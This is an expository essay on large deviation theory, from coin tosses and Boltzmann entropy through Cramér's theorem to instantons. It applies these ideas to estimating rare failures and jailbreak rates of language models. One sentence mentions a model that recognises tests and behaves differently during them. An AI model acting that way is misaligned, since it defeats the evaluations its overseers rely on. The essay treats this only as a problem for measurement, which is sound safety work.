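# Large deviation theory and the rare events that average descriptions miss

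## Averages, typical behaviour and events too rare to sample

Large deviation theory is the branch of probability theory that deals with how probable unlikely departures from typical behaviour are and how they come about. Harald Cramér began it in the 1930s. Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan, and separately Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, made it a general theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Touchette argues in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2009) that physicists had been using the theory without the name for over a hundred years, every time they calculated an entropy.

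Large deviation theory is needed because an ordinary description of a large system can be right about almost everything the system does and contain no information about the one event that matters. An engineer may know the average load on a bridge precisely without knowing how often a load heavy enough to break it occurs. People who test AI language models now face the same problem, because a model that behaves well in every test may still misbehave once in a million uses, and some models are used far more than a million times a day.

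### Gas molecules and coin tosses

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, too many to follow one by one. A physicist instead gives the temperature, the pressure and perhaps the density, which is enough for most purposes. A description that keeps a few averaged quantities and drops the detail of the parts is called macroscopic, or coarse.

One of these numbers, the fraction of molecules in the left half of the container, is the easiest example of why so few suffice. In a thin gas, each molecule is about equally likely to be in either half, nearly independently of the others, so for n molecules this fraction behaves like the fraction of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. With ten molecules, all ten are in the left half about once in every thousand observations. With a hundred, the chance that all are there is below one in 10³⁰.

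Under the law of large numbers, the probability that the average lies within any fixed distance of its expected value, however small, approaches one as n grows. A large system's typical behaviour is what it does with probability close to one, and physicists call the typical value an equilibrium state. The probability of any other behaviour shrinks to zero, but the law does not give the rate at which it shrinks.

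The central limit theorem describes how results vary near the typical value. In n tosses, the number of heads usually differs from n/2 by about √n/2, and these deviations follow the normal (Gaussian) curve. For 10,000 tosses the standard deviation is 50, so about 95% of runs give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads. The theorem needs only the mean and variance of a single toss, which makes it convenient but also explains its limit. Touchette notes that the normal curve is accurate only for deviations of order √n in the total. Seventy per cent heads is a deviation proportional to n, so the theorem gives no useful information about it.

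A macroscopic description that keeps only the mean and variance is the same for any two systems that share those numbers, even if rare events are far more likely in one than in the other. For example, the average of ten independent quantities, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 3 about once in 8 billion tries if each quantity follows a bell curve. If each instead follows the exponential distribution, which describes waiting times for things like radioactive decay, the average exceeds 3 about once in 140,000 tries, more than 50,000 times as often.

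An average of bell-curve quantities follows a bell curve exactly, however many there are. As the number of quantities rises from ten to a hundred, the ordinary fluctuations of the exponential average come closer to that curve, but the ratio between the two systems' probabilities of exceeding 3 grows past 10⁴⁷. Telling the systems apart requires the rate function, which measures how fast the probability of a given departure falls as n grows.

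### What sampling can and cannot count

Most real systems have no known formula for the probability of a rare event, so the obvious alternative is to estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing random cases and counting how often the event occurs. If the true probability is p and the number of samples is N, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N). For a rare event, the error relative to p is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of events. An estimate good to ten per cent therefore needs about a hundred events, however many samples that takes. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a language model fails once in 100,000 questions, estimating its failure rate to within ten per cent takes about ten million answers.

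An event with probability well below 1/N will usually not occur in N trials. Suppose a thousand trials produce no failures. The chance of this result is about 90% if the true failure rate is one in 10,000 and 99.9% if it is one in a million, so the experiment barely distinguishes two rates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

A run with no failures rules out high failure rates. The probability of no failures in N independent trials is (1−p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives very nearly 3/N, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. So a thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. This "rule of three" has been used in medicine for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.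 According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators now require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

The same limit looks a little different when one asks how far a clean result should shift an opinion. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model, one with a given rate of harmful answers and one with half that rate, and works out how much a clean run of 520 prompts favours the safer one. (520 is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.)

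| Rates under comparison | Factor by which a clean run of 520 raises the odds of the lower rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | about 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | about 1.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 200,000 | less than 1.005 |

For common failures (first row), a benchmark of ordinary size is good evidence, so Kaur is right that such tests are not worthless. But once the higher of the two rates falls below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

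All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases one cares about. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it breaks both assumptions, and increasing N does not help. A procedure that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones does. In Kaur's illustrative example, one such procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. A single attempt that fails to elicit harm then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-a-thousand level. The rates are invented, but they illustrate how changing what one samples can help, as well as changing how much.

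### Language models and three sources of chance

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input.

A language model is a neural network that takes a prompt, cut by a program into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and "greedy" decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token.

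So a statement like "the model fails with probability one in a million" is incomplete until one knows what is random.

The randomness may be in the weights. Training starts from random weights, and much of the mathematical theory concerns how often a network in that initial state computes something strange. This probability describes the population of networks that could have been drawn, but a company that has trained and released one model has already drawn its starting weights.

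The randomness may come from the inputs, with the weights fixed and the prompts varying. Kim and colleagues isolated this source by generating about 100,000 versions of each of several school arithmetic problems and taking a majority vote over repeated answers to each version, which removes most of the randomness from token sampling. The remaining failures were spread very unevenly across the versions. On a problem about coloured juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, came from versions in which 2/7 of the balls were blue.

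The randomness may also be in the outputs, when the weights and the prompt are fixed and only the token draws vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

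An automatic judge scored those answers, and with this many answers per request, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get a flag even if every answer were harmless. The Olmo result is somewhat reassuring. If the judge errs equally often on every model, its errors can explain flags on at most 17.9% of requests for any of them, which is less than half of the Llama figure. However, the judge may err more often on some models than on others.

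Ordinary safety tests sample very few answers per prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three samples. The approximation 3/N is inaccurate for so few samples, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the failure rate of each such pair, so a prompt that fails more than half the time can still pass.

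Whether the rarity of a failure comes from the inputs or the outputs matters in practice, even when the overall average is the same. One model might always fail on one prompt in a million, while another fails on every prompt with probability one in a million. Their failure rates over random traffic are equal, but anyone who finds the bad prompt for the first model can make it fail at will, whereas the second takes about a million attempts for each failure.

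### Why one in a million is not rare enough

At a million queries a day, a failure with probability one in a million happens about once a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%. The expected number of failures equals the number of queries times the failure probability. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this rule to turn test results into expected incidents. This is a first approximation that treats queries as independent under fixed conditions, so it leaves out users who deliberately try again after a refusal.

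A million queries a day is also a small service by current standards. People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, a failure that affects one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day. The number of messages has probably risen since. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then, and OpenAI later reported 1.2 billion active users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

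Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with deployments that handle billions of queries a day. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials, representative of real traffic, and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, or 750,000 failures a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume. To lower that bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 7.5 billion trials without a failure, equal to three days of ChatGPT traffic, and would have to check every answer.

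Evidence about probabilities this small has to come mostly from other kinds of work. Mathematicians prove theorems and solve simplified models exactly, which shows how rare events behave in the model but not how closely the model resembles a real system. Oceanographers have wave records long enough to contain rogue waves, which are more than about twice the average height of the highest third of the waves around them. Experimental physicists record rare events in the laboratory and compare how they unfold with the theory's predictions. Other researchers run simulations that steer a system toward the event, then correct the count for the steering. Anthropic extrapolated from the riskiest queries in a small test to the far larger number a deployed model will receive. The most ambitious and least developed approach is to calculate a neural network's rare behaviour from its weights, without running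 it on samples.

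## Rate functions: how fast the probability of a deviation falls

Suppose a system has n independent parts with light tails, meaning that extreme values of a part become rare at least exponentially fast. Then the probability of an untypical average falls exponentially with n:

P(average near x) ≈ exp(−n I(x))

The function I, called the rate function, is zero at the typical value and positive elsewhere. The larger I(x) is, the faster the probability of an average near x falls as the system grows. For quantities that follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, Touchette gives I(x) = x − 1 − ln x. For bell-curve quantities with the same mean and standard deviation, I(x) = (x − 1)²/2. At x = 3 these rates are about 0.90 and 2. They differ by exactly ln 3, so each quantity added to the average roughly triples the ratio of the exponential probability to the bell-curve probability.

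### Boltzmann's counting and Einstein's reversal

Ludwig Boltzmann worked out the first rate function in 1877 by counting arrangements of gas molecules. As Landsman (2026) explains in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, Boltzmann let each molecule have one of finitely many energies and described the gas only by the fraction p_j of molecules at each energy. If n_j of the n molecules have the j-th energy, n!/(n₁! n₂! …) arrangements of the individual molecules produce the same fractions. For large n, Stirling's approximation (n! ≈ nⁿe⁻ⁿ) turns this number into exp(nS), where S = −Σ p_j ln p_j is the entropy per molecule. Boltzmann identified equilibrium with the fractions that have the most arrangements at the given total energy.

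The same counting works for coins. A thousand tosses have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about e⁶⁹³, and a fair coin makes them all equally likely. To leading order, e³²⁵ of them contain 900 heads. So the probability of 90% heads is about e⁻³⁶⁸, a rate of 0.368 per toss. For any fraction r of heads, the rate function is

I(r) = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

Boltzmann's gravestone bears the formula S = k log W, which links the entropy S of a whole system to its number of arrangements W through a constant k. (It was Max Planck who first wrote it that way.) To use it one needs a microscopic theory good enough to count arrangements. In 1910 Albert Einstein turned the formula round. Entropy is something one can measure in a laboratory, so he took it as known and calculated the probability of a fluctuation from it:

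P ≈ exp((S − S₀)/k)

Here S₀ is the entropy at equilibrium and S is the entropy of the fluctuating state. *Between equilibrium and fluctuation* (2026) traces this reasoning to Einstein's work of 1905, when he also lacked a microscopic model. The 1910 paper applied it to the cloudiness of fluids near their critical point, and Einstein claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy. In *Large deviations and the Boltzmann entropy formula*, Jona-Lasinio (2014) considers this probably the first large deviation estimate in statistical physics, though Touchette credits Boltzmann.

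Einstein's formula is easy to check for a thin gas. Squeezing n molecules into half their volume at constant temperature lowers the entropy by nk ln 2, so the formula gives a probability of 2⁻ⁿ that they all gather in the left half by chance. The coin-toss calculation gives the same result by counting outcomes.

### Cramér's theorem

Harald Cramér came to the problem from insurance. A company that expects n claims wants to know how likely their total is to exceed its expected value by an amount proportional to n. His answer, in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, English translation 2018), applies to independent quantities X that share one distribution with mean μ. It starts from the cumulant generating function

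λ(θ) = ln E[exp(θX)]

where E denotes the expected value and θ is any real number. Cramér required λ(θ) to be finite for θ in some interval around zero, which excludes heavy tails. In its modern form, the theorem is that for x above μ,

(1/n) ln P(average ≥ x) → −I(x), with I(x) = max over θ of {θx − λ(θ)}

A Legendre transform turns λ into I. In practice, one computes I(x) by finding the θ at which the slope of λ equals x and substituting it into θx − λ(θ). The proof has two halves, and the difference between them matters later.

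The upper half is the Chernoff bound. Take any θ ≥ 0. Whenever the average is at least x, the quantity exp(θ × total) is at least exp(θnx). A nonnegative quantity with expected value m can reach a level L with probability at most m/L, and because the X's are independent, the expected value here is exp(nλ(θ)). Hence

P(average ≥ x) ≤ exp(−n(θx − λ(θ)))

Every θ gives a valid bound, and the tightest is exp(−nI(x)). The argument works for every n, not only large n. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) also derives this half of the theorem for every sample size.

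The lower half shows that the true probability is not much smaller than the bound. It uses tilting, which multiplies the probability of each value X by exp(θX) and then rescales so that the probabilities again add up to one. With the right θ, the tilted distribution has mean x, so the rare average becomes typical. Any particular sequence with average x is exp(−nI(x)) times as probable under the original distribution as under the tilted one. Under the tilted distribution, the average falls between x and x + ε with probability close to one half once n is large. The original probability is therefore at least about half of exp(−n(I(x) + θε)). Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the probability decays at an exponential rate no faster than I(x). The actuary Fredrik Esscher had used the same reweighting in 1932, and people who simulate rare events now use it to make those events common, a technique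 called importance sampling.

For a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, λ(θ) = ln((1 + e^θ)/2). Tilting the coin with θ = ln 9 makes it land heads 90% of the time. The rate at 90% heads is therefore 0.9 ln 9 − ln 5 ≈ 0.368, which matches the result from counting.

### How far off the normal curve is

Near the mean, every rate function of this kind looks like the parabola (x − μ)²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of one quantity. This is the central limit theorem in another form. For a fair coin the parabola is 2(r − ½)², and further out it drifts away from the true rate:

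| Share of heads | True rate | Gaussian rate | Factor by which the Gaussian exponent overstates the probability at 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0201 | 0.0200 | about 1.1 |
| 70% | 0.0823 | 0.0800 | about 10 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.180 | about 340,000 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.320 | about e⁴⁸, or 7 × 10²⁰ |

Even in the last row, the parabola's rate is off by only 13%. But the exponent multiplies this error by n, so the probability is off by twenty orders of magnitude. The parabola also gives a finite rate (0.72) to 110% heads, which is impossible and so has an infinite true rate.

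The normal curve overestimates the probability of extreme results for the coin and underestimates it for exponential waiting times. Cramér found that for skewed distributions, once a deviation grows faster than n^(1/6) standard deviations, the ratio of the true probability to the normal one goes to zero or to infinity, depending on the direction of the skew. For a million terms, n^(1/6) is only ten.

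### Whole distributions and dependent parts

An average discards most of what happened. Ivan Sanov's theorem of 1957, which Boltzmann had largely anticipated, covers the full table of frequencies. Suppose each of n independent draws gives outcome j with probability q_j. The probability that the observed frequencies come out near some other table p is about exp(−n D(p‖q)), where

D(p‖q) = Σ p_j ln(p_j/q_j)

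is the relative entropy of p with respect to q. It is zero only when the two tables agree. For example, a fair die that shows threes half the time and sixes half the time has produced a table with relative entropy ln 3, about 1.10. In a thousand rolls the probability of this is about e⁻¹¹⁰⁰.

That table has an average of 4.5, where 3.5 is typical. Many tables share this average, and on an exponential scale the most probable one determines how rare the average is. More generally, by the contraction principle, the rate of a coarse quantity is the smallest rate among all the detailed states that produce it. For the die, the smallest rate belongs to a tilted table whose frequencies rise steadily from 5.4% ones to 34.7% sixes. Its relative entropy is 0.178, so an average of 4.5 or more in a thousand rolls has a probability of about e⁻¹⁷⁸. Almost all of that probability comes from sequences of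 rolls with frequencies close to the tilted table's, a result known as Gibbs conditioning.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the Gärtner–Ellis theorem removes it. For a quantity A_n that depends on n parts in any way, one defines

λ(θ) = limit of (1/n) ln E[exp(nθA_n)]

If this limit exists and is differentiable for every θ, then A_n has a rate function given by the same Legendre transform. Touchette applies the theorem to a string of random bits in which each bit differs from the one before with probability α. The expected value is then a product of n matrices, so λ(θ) is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of a two-by-two matrix.

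Dependence between bits can change the rate for 90% ones considerably. With α = 0.5 the bits are independent and the rate is 0.368, as before. If each bit repeats its predecessor three times in four (α = 0.25), the rate drops to 0.132. If it switches three times in four (α = 0.75), the rate rises to 0.851. All three sources produce half ones and half zeros in the long run, but over a thousand bits their probabilities of 90% ones are about e⁻³⁶⁸, e⁻¹³² and e⁻⁸⁵¹ respectively. Treating the repeating source as independent would therefore understate the probability by a factor of about e²³⁶.

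### Entropy and free energy

Equilibrium physics uses the same two functions under other names. Consider a system of n particles in which every microstate (a complete specification of all the particles) is equally likely. The number of microstates with energy u per particle grows as exp(n s(u)), where s is the entropy per particle. Dividing by the total number of microstates gives the probability of that energy, so the rate function is a constant minus s(u). The rate function is therefore lowest where the entropy is highest, which makes the state of maximum entropy the typical state.

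The free energy corresponds to the cumulant generating function. Physicists obtain it from the partition function Z(β), the sum of exp(−β × energy) over all microstates, where β is the inverse temperature. Up to a constant, Z is an expected value of the kind that appears in Cramér's theorem, with −β in place of θ. Writing φ(β) for −(1/n) ln Z(β),

φ(β) = min over u of {βu − s(u)}

which is the textbook relation F = U − TS, after division by β. Students of thermodynamics usually meet this Legendre transform as a trick for changing variables. In large deviation theory it appears because one term dominates a sum of exponentials.

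Contact with a heat bath tilts the distribution. It multiplies the probability of each microstate by exp(−β × energy), so an energy that was rare under equal weighting becomes typical. The energy per particle then has the rate function βu − s(u) − φ(β). When physicists minimise a free energy, they are finding where this function is zero.

### Where the exponent misleads

A rate function gives the exponent of a probability but not the factor in front of it. For 90% heads or more in a thousand tosses, e⁻³⁶⁸ is about 21 times the exact value, which hardly matters for a number near 10⁻¹⁶¹. In smaller systems, the factor can matter a good deal. For the probability that the average of ten exponential quantities exceeds 3, exp(−nI) gives about 1 in 8,200, but the true value is 1 in 140,000. Cramér calculated the factor as 1/√n times a series in powers of 1/n, but under an extra condition that coin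 tossing does not meet. Later mathematicians showed that the exponent does not need this condition.

How large n must be also varies from case to case, and the theorem's limit does not determine it. For instance, a probability of exp(−0.368n + 10√n) has exactly the coin's rate, but at n = 1,000 it is about e⁻⁵², not e⁻³⁶⁸.

The Legendre transform can also fail, because it produces only convex functions, which have a single valley, and some rate functions have two. Touchette's example is an average of n standard bell-curve quantities, plus a single shared coin flip that moves the whole result up or down by 1. Results near +1 and −1 are both typical. For a result near 0, the average must cancel the shift. The rate for this is ½, so with n = 100 the probability is of order e⁻⁵⁰. The Legendre transform of λ gives a rate of zero everywhere between −1 and +1, which makes this extremely rare result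 look typical. In such cases λ has a kink, which is why the Gärtner–Ellis theorem requires λ to be differentiable. But a kink does not prove that the true rate function has two valleys, because a rate function with a straight stretch also produces one.

Such kinks occur at first-order phase transitions such as boiling, where the energy per particle jumps at a single temperature. A related problem arises in the two-dimensional Ising model of a magnet, a square grid of n spins that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. Below the critical temperature, the rate function for the average magnetisation is zero over a whole interval. Values inside the interval are still rare because they require the grid to split into an up region and a down region, and the longer the boundary between them, the less likely the split. The boundary's length grows only as √n, so the probability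 falls as exp(−a√n) for some positive a. The rate function is zero there because it captures only exponents proportional to n.

### Estimates and bounds

Anyone certifying that a bridge or a piece of software fails less than once in a billion uses has to distinguish an asymptotic estimate from a bound. Cramér's limit is an asymptotic estimate, which describes how the probability behaves as n grows without end but does not constrain it at any particular n. The Chernoff bound holds at every n. For a thousand tosses of a fair coin, it guarantees that the probability of 90% heads or more is at most e⁻³⁶⁸.

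Landsman's proof of Sanov's theorem includes an upper bound that holds for every n, equal to the exponential estimate times (n + 1) raised to the number of possible outcomes. For the event that a die averages 4.5 or more over a hundred rolls, this bound is about 19,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The Chernoff bound for the same event is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

The harder problem is that the Chernoff bound requires λ(θ), or at least an upper limit on it, and for most real systems λ is unknown. If λ is estimated from samples, the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Suppose a loss is 0 except once in a million times, when it is 100. At θ = 0.2 the true expected value of exp(θX) is about 486, nearly all of it from the rare loss. A thousand sampled losses will almost certainly all be 0 and give an estimate of 1. The resulting bound would be far too small, for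 the same reason that counting failures in a thousand trials misses rare ones.

If there is a known limit on how large each quantity can be, the probability of a deviation can be bounded without knowing λ. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that if n independent quantities all lie between 0 and 1, their average exceeds its expected value by δ or more with probability at most exp(−2nδ²), whatever their distributions. For 90% heads in a thousand tosses, this gives e⁻³²⁰. The exponent is the same as the normal curve's, so the bound is an equally poor estimate, but it is guaranteed to hold.

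## How a rare event happens: the most likely path

By the contraction principle, the most probable of the detailed states that produce a rare event determines how rare the event is. It also describes what the system looks like when the event happens. If every other way of producing the event has a larger exponent, those alternatives together account for almost none of its occurrences in a large system. *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory* (Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) describes rare events as happening, in many cases, in their "least unlikely form".

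### A die that averages 4.5

Suppose someone rolls a fair die a thousand times and reports only that the average was at least 4.5. The tilted table from Sanov's theorem gives the frequencies to expect:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Given an average of at least 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

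Each face is about 1.45 times as common as the one below it.

The Gibbs conditioning principle also describes individual rolls. In Grendar's informal version, from *Gibbs conditioning extended, Boltzmann conditioning introduced*, any fixed number of the rolls behave as if they came independently from the tilted die. The chance that the first two rolls were both sixes is therefore about 12%, compared with 2.8% for a fair die. The principle cannot cover all the rolls at once because, if the average is exactly 4.5, for instance, the first 999 rolls determine the last.

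Oldrich Vasicek proved a version of the Gibbs conditioning principle for a single draw, Imre Csiszár extended it to several, and Amir Dembo and Ofer Zeitouni later gave it its name. Cator and Ferrari (2025), in *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables*, prove it for parts that have different distributions, under conditions that ensure, roughly, that many parts share the deviation. They also show how it can fail. For example, if independent bell-curve quantities have variances 1, ½, ¼ and so on, totaling 2, fixing their sum cuts the variance of the first from 1 to ½. Tilting would shift its mean but leave its variance at 1, so the tilted distribution is wrong. The principle fails here because the first quantity accounts for at least half the total variance, however many others are added.

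### The action of a path

A rare event in a system that changes over time has a history, and one can ask which history is the most probable. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell answered this for systems with weak noise. Let x be a quantity that drifts at a rate b(x) while random noise pushes it about:

dx = b(x) dt + √ε dW

Here ε is the strength of the noise. W is Brownian motion, whose change over a short time Δt follows a bell curve with variance Δt.

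To follow a chosen path x(t), the noise has to supply the difference between the path's velocity ẋ and the drift b(x) at every moment. Over one short interval, the probability of this is proportional to exp(−(ẋ − b)²Δt/(2ε)). Multiplying over all the intervals gives

P(history near x(t)) ≈ exp(−A/ε), with A = ½ ∫ (ẋ − b(x))² dt

The quantity A, called the action, is a rate function for whole paths, with 1/ε in place of n. A path that follows the drift has zero action because it can occur without noise.

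Among all the paths that end in the rare event, the one with the smallest action is the most likely path, or instanton, a term from quantum field theory. Its action determines how fast the event's probability falls as the noise weakens. If this path is unique, then, given that the event occurs, the probability that a history stays within any fixed distance of the path goes to one as ε goes to zero.

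Finding the minimiser is the same problem as finding the path of a particle in classical mechanics. For a single variable it leads to two equations:

ẋ = b(x) + p
ṗ = −b′(x) p

where p(t) is the push that the noise supplies and b′ is the slope of the drift. The starting state fixes x at the beginning, and the event fixes a condition at the end.

### A worked example

The simplest case is a particle on a spring in a thick fluid:

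dx = −x dt + √ε dW

Without noise the particle returns to zero. How does it come to be at a height a? Suppose it arrives at time 0 after resting near zero in the distant past. With b(x) = −x, the second equation becomes ṗ = p, so the push grows exponentially, and the solution is

p(t) = 2a eᵗ, x(t) = a eᵗ

Half of the push cancels the spring and the other half moves the particle. The action is ½ ∫ 4a² e²ᵗ dt from the distant past to time 0, which equals a², so the probability of reaching a falls as exp(−a²/ε). This agrees with the exact long-run distribution of the particle's position, which is a bell curve with variance ε/2.

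Without noise, a particle released at *a* falls back along *a* e⁻ᵗ. The most likely path up is therefore the most likely path down reversed in time, so a typical large excursion looks the same forwards and backwards.

Other routes have a larger action. A particle that climbs at constant speed from 0 to a in one unit of time, for example, has an action of 7a²/6, about 17% above the minimum. With a = 1 and ε = 0.01, a path near this straight route is about 17 million times less likely than one near the instanton.

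In this example, the histories that end at a have an average of exactly a eᵗ at any noise level, and their standard deviation around it never exceeds √(ε/2), or about 0.07 when ε = 0.01. Dykman (2008), in *Distribution of Fluctuational Paths in Noise-Driven Systems*, calls the dynamics of such a system essentially deterministic during a large fluctuation.

The same mathematics applies to the coarse quantities of the earlier sections, such as the energy or magnetisation per particle. Touchette models such a quantity as a variable that drifts toward equilibrium while subject to noise of strength 1/n, where n is the number of particles. The most likely path then describes how a large system leaves equilibrium, and its action recovers the equilibrium rate function.

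### Escape over a barrier

Now let the drift push the particle downhill in a landscape U(x), so that b(x) = −U′(x). The integrand of the action can be rewritten as

½(ẋ + U′)² = ½(ẋ − U′)² + 2ẋU′

The last term integrates to twice the change in height for every path. The other term is never negative and is zero only when ẋ = U′, which is the downhill motion reversed. So the least action for any climb is twice the height climbed. For the spring, U = x²/2, so the least action is again a².

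A particle in one of two neighbouring valleys crosses by climbing to the lowest pass between them, then sliding down the other side without further help from the noise. If the pass is ΔU above the valley floor, the typical waiting time grows as exp(2ΔU/ε). Chemists know this as the Arrhenius law for reaction rates. When 2ΔU/ε is 10, the exponential factor is about 22,000, and halving the noise strength ε raises it to about 485 million.

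The leading-order theory does not determine how long the crossing takes. The landscape is level at the top of the pass, so the particle can wait there for any length of time without adding to the action. *Computing transition rates for the 1-D stochastic Ginzburg--Landau--Allen--Cahn equation* (2015) points out that this wait is not arbitrary when the noise is small but finite.

### Optimal fluctuations and Lifshitz tails

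The most likely form of a rare event can also be an arrangement in space. In a pure semiconductor crystal, electrons cannot have energies within a certain gap. Randomly scattered impurities change the electric potential, and where they happen to form a deep enough well, it can hold an electron at an energy inside the gap. The density of these energy levels falls off exponentially away from the gap's edge. Physicists call this a Lifshitz tail. The levels in it affect transistors and limit the efficiency of solar cells.

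Most random arrangements of impurities produce no level far from the edge. *Impurity-induced states in conventional and unconventional superconductors* defines the "optimal fluctuation" as the most probable arrangement that does produce a level at a given energy. To estimate its shape, suppose the random potential V has the weight exp(−∫V²/(2w²)), where w measures the strength of the disorder. In d dimensions, the exponent for a well of depth U and width L has a size of about U²Lᵈ/w². In suitable units, confining an electron to a width L gives it a kinetic energy of about 1/L², so a well of depth U must be at least about 1/√U wide to hold a level. For the narrowest such well, the exponent has a size of about U^(2−d/2)/w². This grows with U in one, two or three dimensions, so the most probable well is the shallowest one that can hold the level. For a level a distance |E| from the edge, its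 depth is about |E|, and the density of levels falls as exp(−c|E|^(2−d/2)/w²) for some constant c.

Rozas Garcia and Hofmann (2023) solve the problem precisely in *Fluctuation corrections to Lifshitz tails in disordered systems*. In one dimension, the most likely well is a smooth dip, V(x) = −2|E| sech²(x√|E|), where sech is a bell-shaped function with exponential tails. The well's lowest point is twice as deep as the energy level it holds. The exponents are 2.67|E|^(3/2)/w² in one dimension, 11.70|E|/w² in two and 37.79|E|^(1/2)/w² in three.

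This picture changes if the electron's kinetic energy grows as its momentum raised to a power below d/2. A deeper, narrower well then becomes more likely. The optimal fluctuation shrinks until it occupies about one atomic site, according to *Coexistence of localized and extended states in the Anderson model* (2023). A description that treats the crystal as continuous no longer works, because the rare event depends on detail at the scale of single atoms.

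### Shocks in a model of turbulence

Instantons also describe extreme events in fluids. A common test case is the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional simplification of the equations of fluid flow. Where fast fluid runs into slower fluid, the drop in velocity steepens into a shock, and viscosity limits its steepness. For extremely steep shocks, an approximate solution of the instanton equations gives a probability that falls as exp(−c g^(3/2)), where g is the steepness and c is a constant.

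Large simulations by Toshiyuki Gotoh gave an exponent of about 1.15 instead of 1.5, and researchers debated whether instantons mattered in this problem at all. Grafke, Grauer and Schäfer (2015) report in *The instanton method and its numerical implementation in fluid mechanics* that they and colleagues got 1.16 when they solved the instanton equations numerically for Gotoh's settings. The instanton did describe the shocks in Gotoh's simulations, but the exponent of 1.5 holds only for steeper shocks. The team also extracted the predicted history directly from simulated flows.

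The matching exponents are good evidence about how the probability falls, but they do not test its absolute size. Grafke and colleagues note that in a related model of a substance carried by a turbulent flow, predictions improved dramatically once researchers included fluctuations around the instanton.

### When the principle fails or misleads

There may be more than one best way for a rare event to happen. If we were told that the die's average was at least one point away from 3.5, the high table above and its mirror image would be equally likely. About half of such runs would have 35% sixes and the other half 5%. Averaging over all of them gives 20% sixes, which describes neither kind of run. Symmetry guarantees the equal split in this example, but in general the factors in front of the exponentials can differ and favour one of the tied tables, contrary to Grendar's argument that they always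 share the probability equally. Paths can tie as well. *Escape over a saddle by coloured noise* (2025) notes that at least one optimal path exists under standard conditions, but that it need not be unique.

A more serious problem arises when the best way has a vast number of near-equals. Draw a hundred independent numbers from the standard bell curve and consider two events:

- Their sum is at least 120.
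- The sum of their squares is at least 144.

The single most likely point in the first event has all hundred numbers equal to 1.2. This point is also in the second event, and no point there is more likely. Its exponent gives the same probability estimate for both events, e⁻⁷², or about 5 × 10⁻³². For the sum, the true probability is about 2 × 10⁻³³, so the estimate is about 30 times too large, which is a small error on this scale. For the squares, the true probability is roughly 1 in 400.

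The difference comes from the shape of the events. Dematteis, Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components*, give conditions under which one point dominates, including that the whole event lies on the far side of a flat surface through that point. The event for the sum meets this condition. The total of the squares, however, can reach 144 in any direction of a hundred-dimensional space, and the number of directions outweighs the small probability of each. When the total is many times its typical value of 100, the exponential decay in probability eventually outweighs the number of directions, but 144 is far too low for that.

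Choosing a better coarse quantity removes most of the error in the estimate. Applied to the average of the squares, Cramér's theorem gives a rate of 0.038 per number and a probability of about 2%, which is within a factor of ten of the true value. The most likely way to get large squares is a wider spread of values, which a single point cannot represent.

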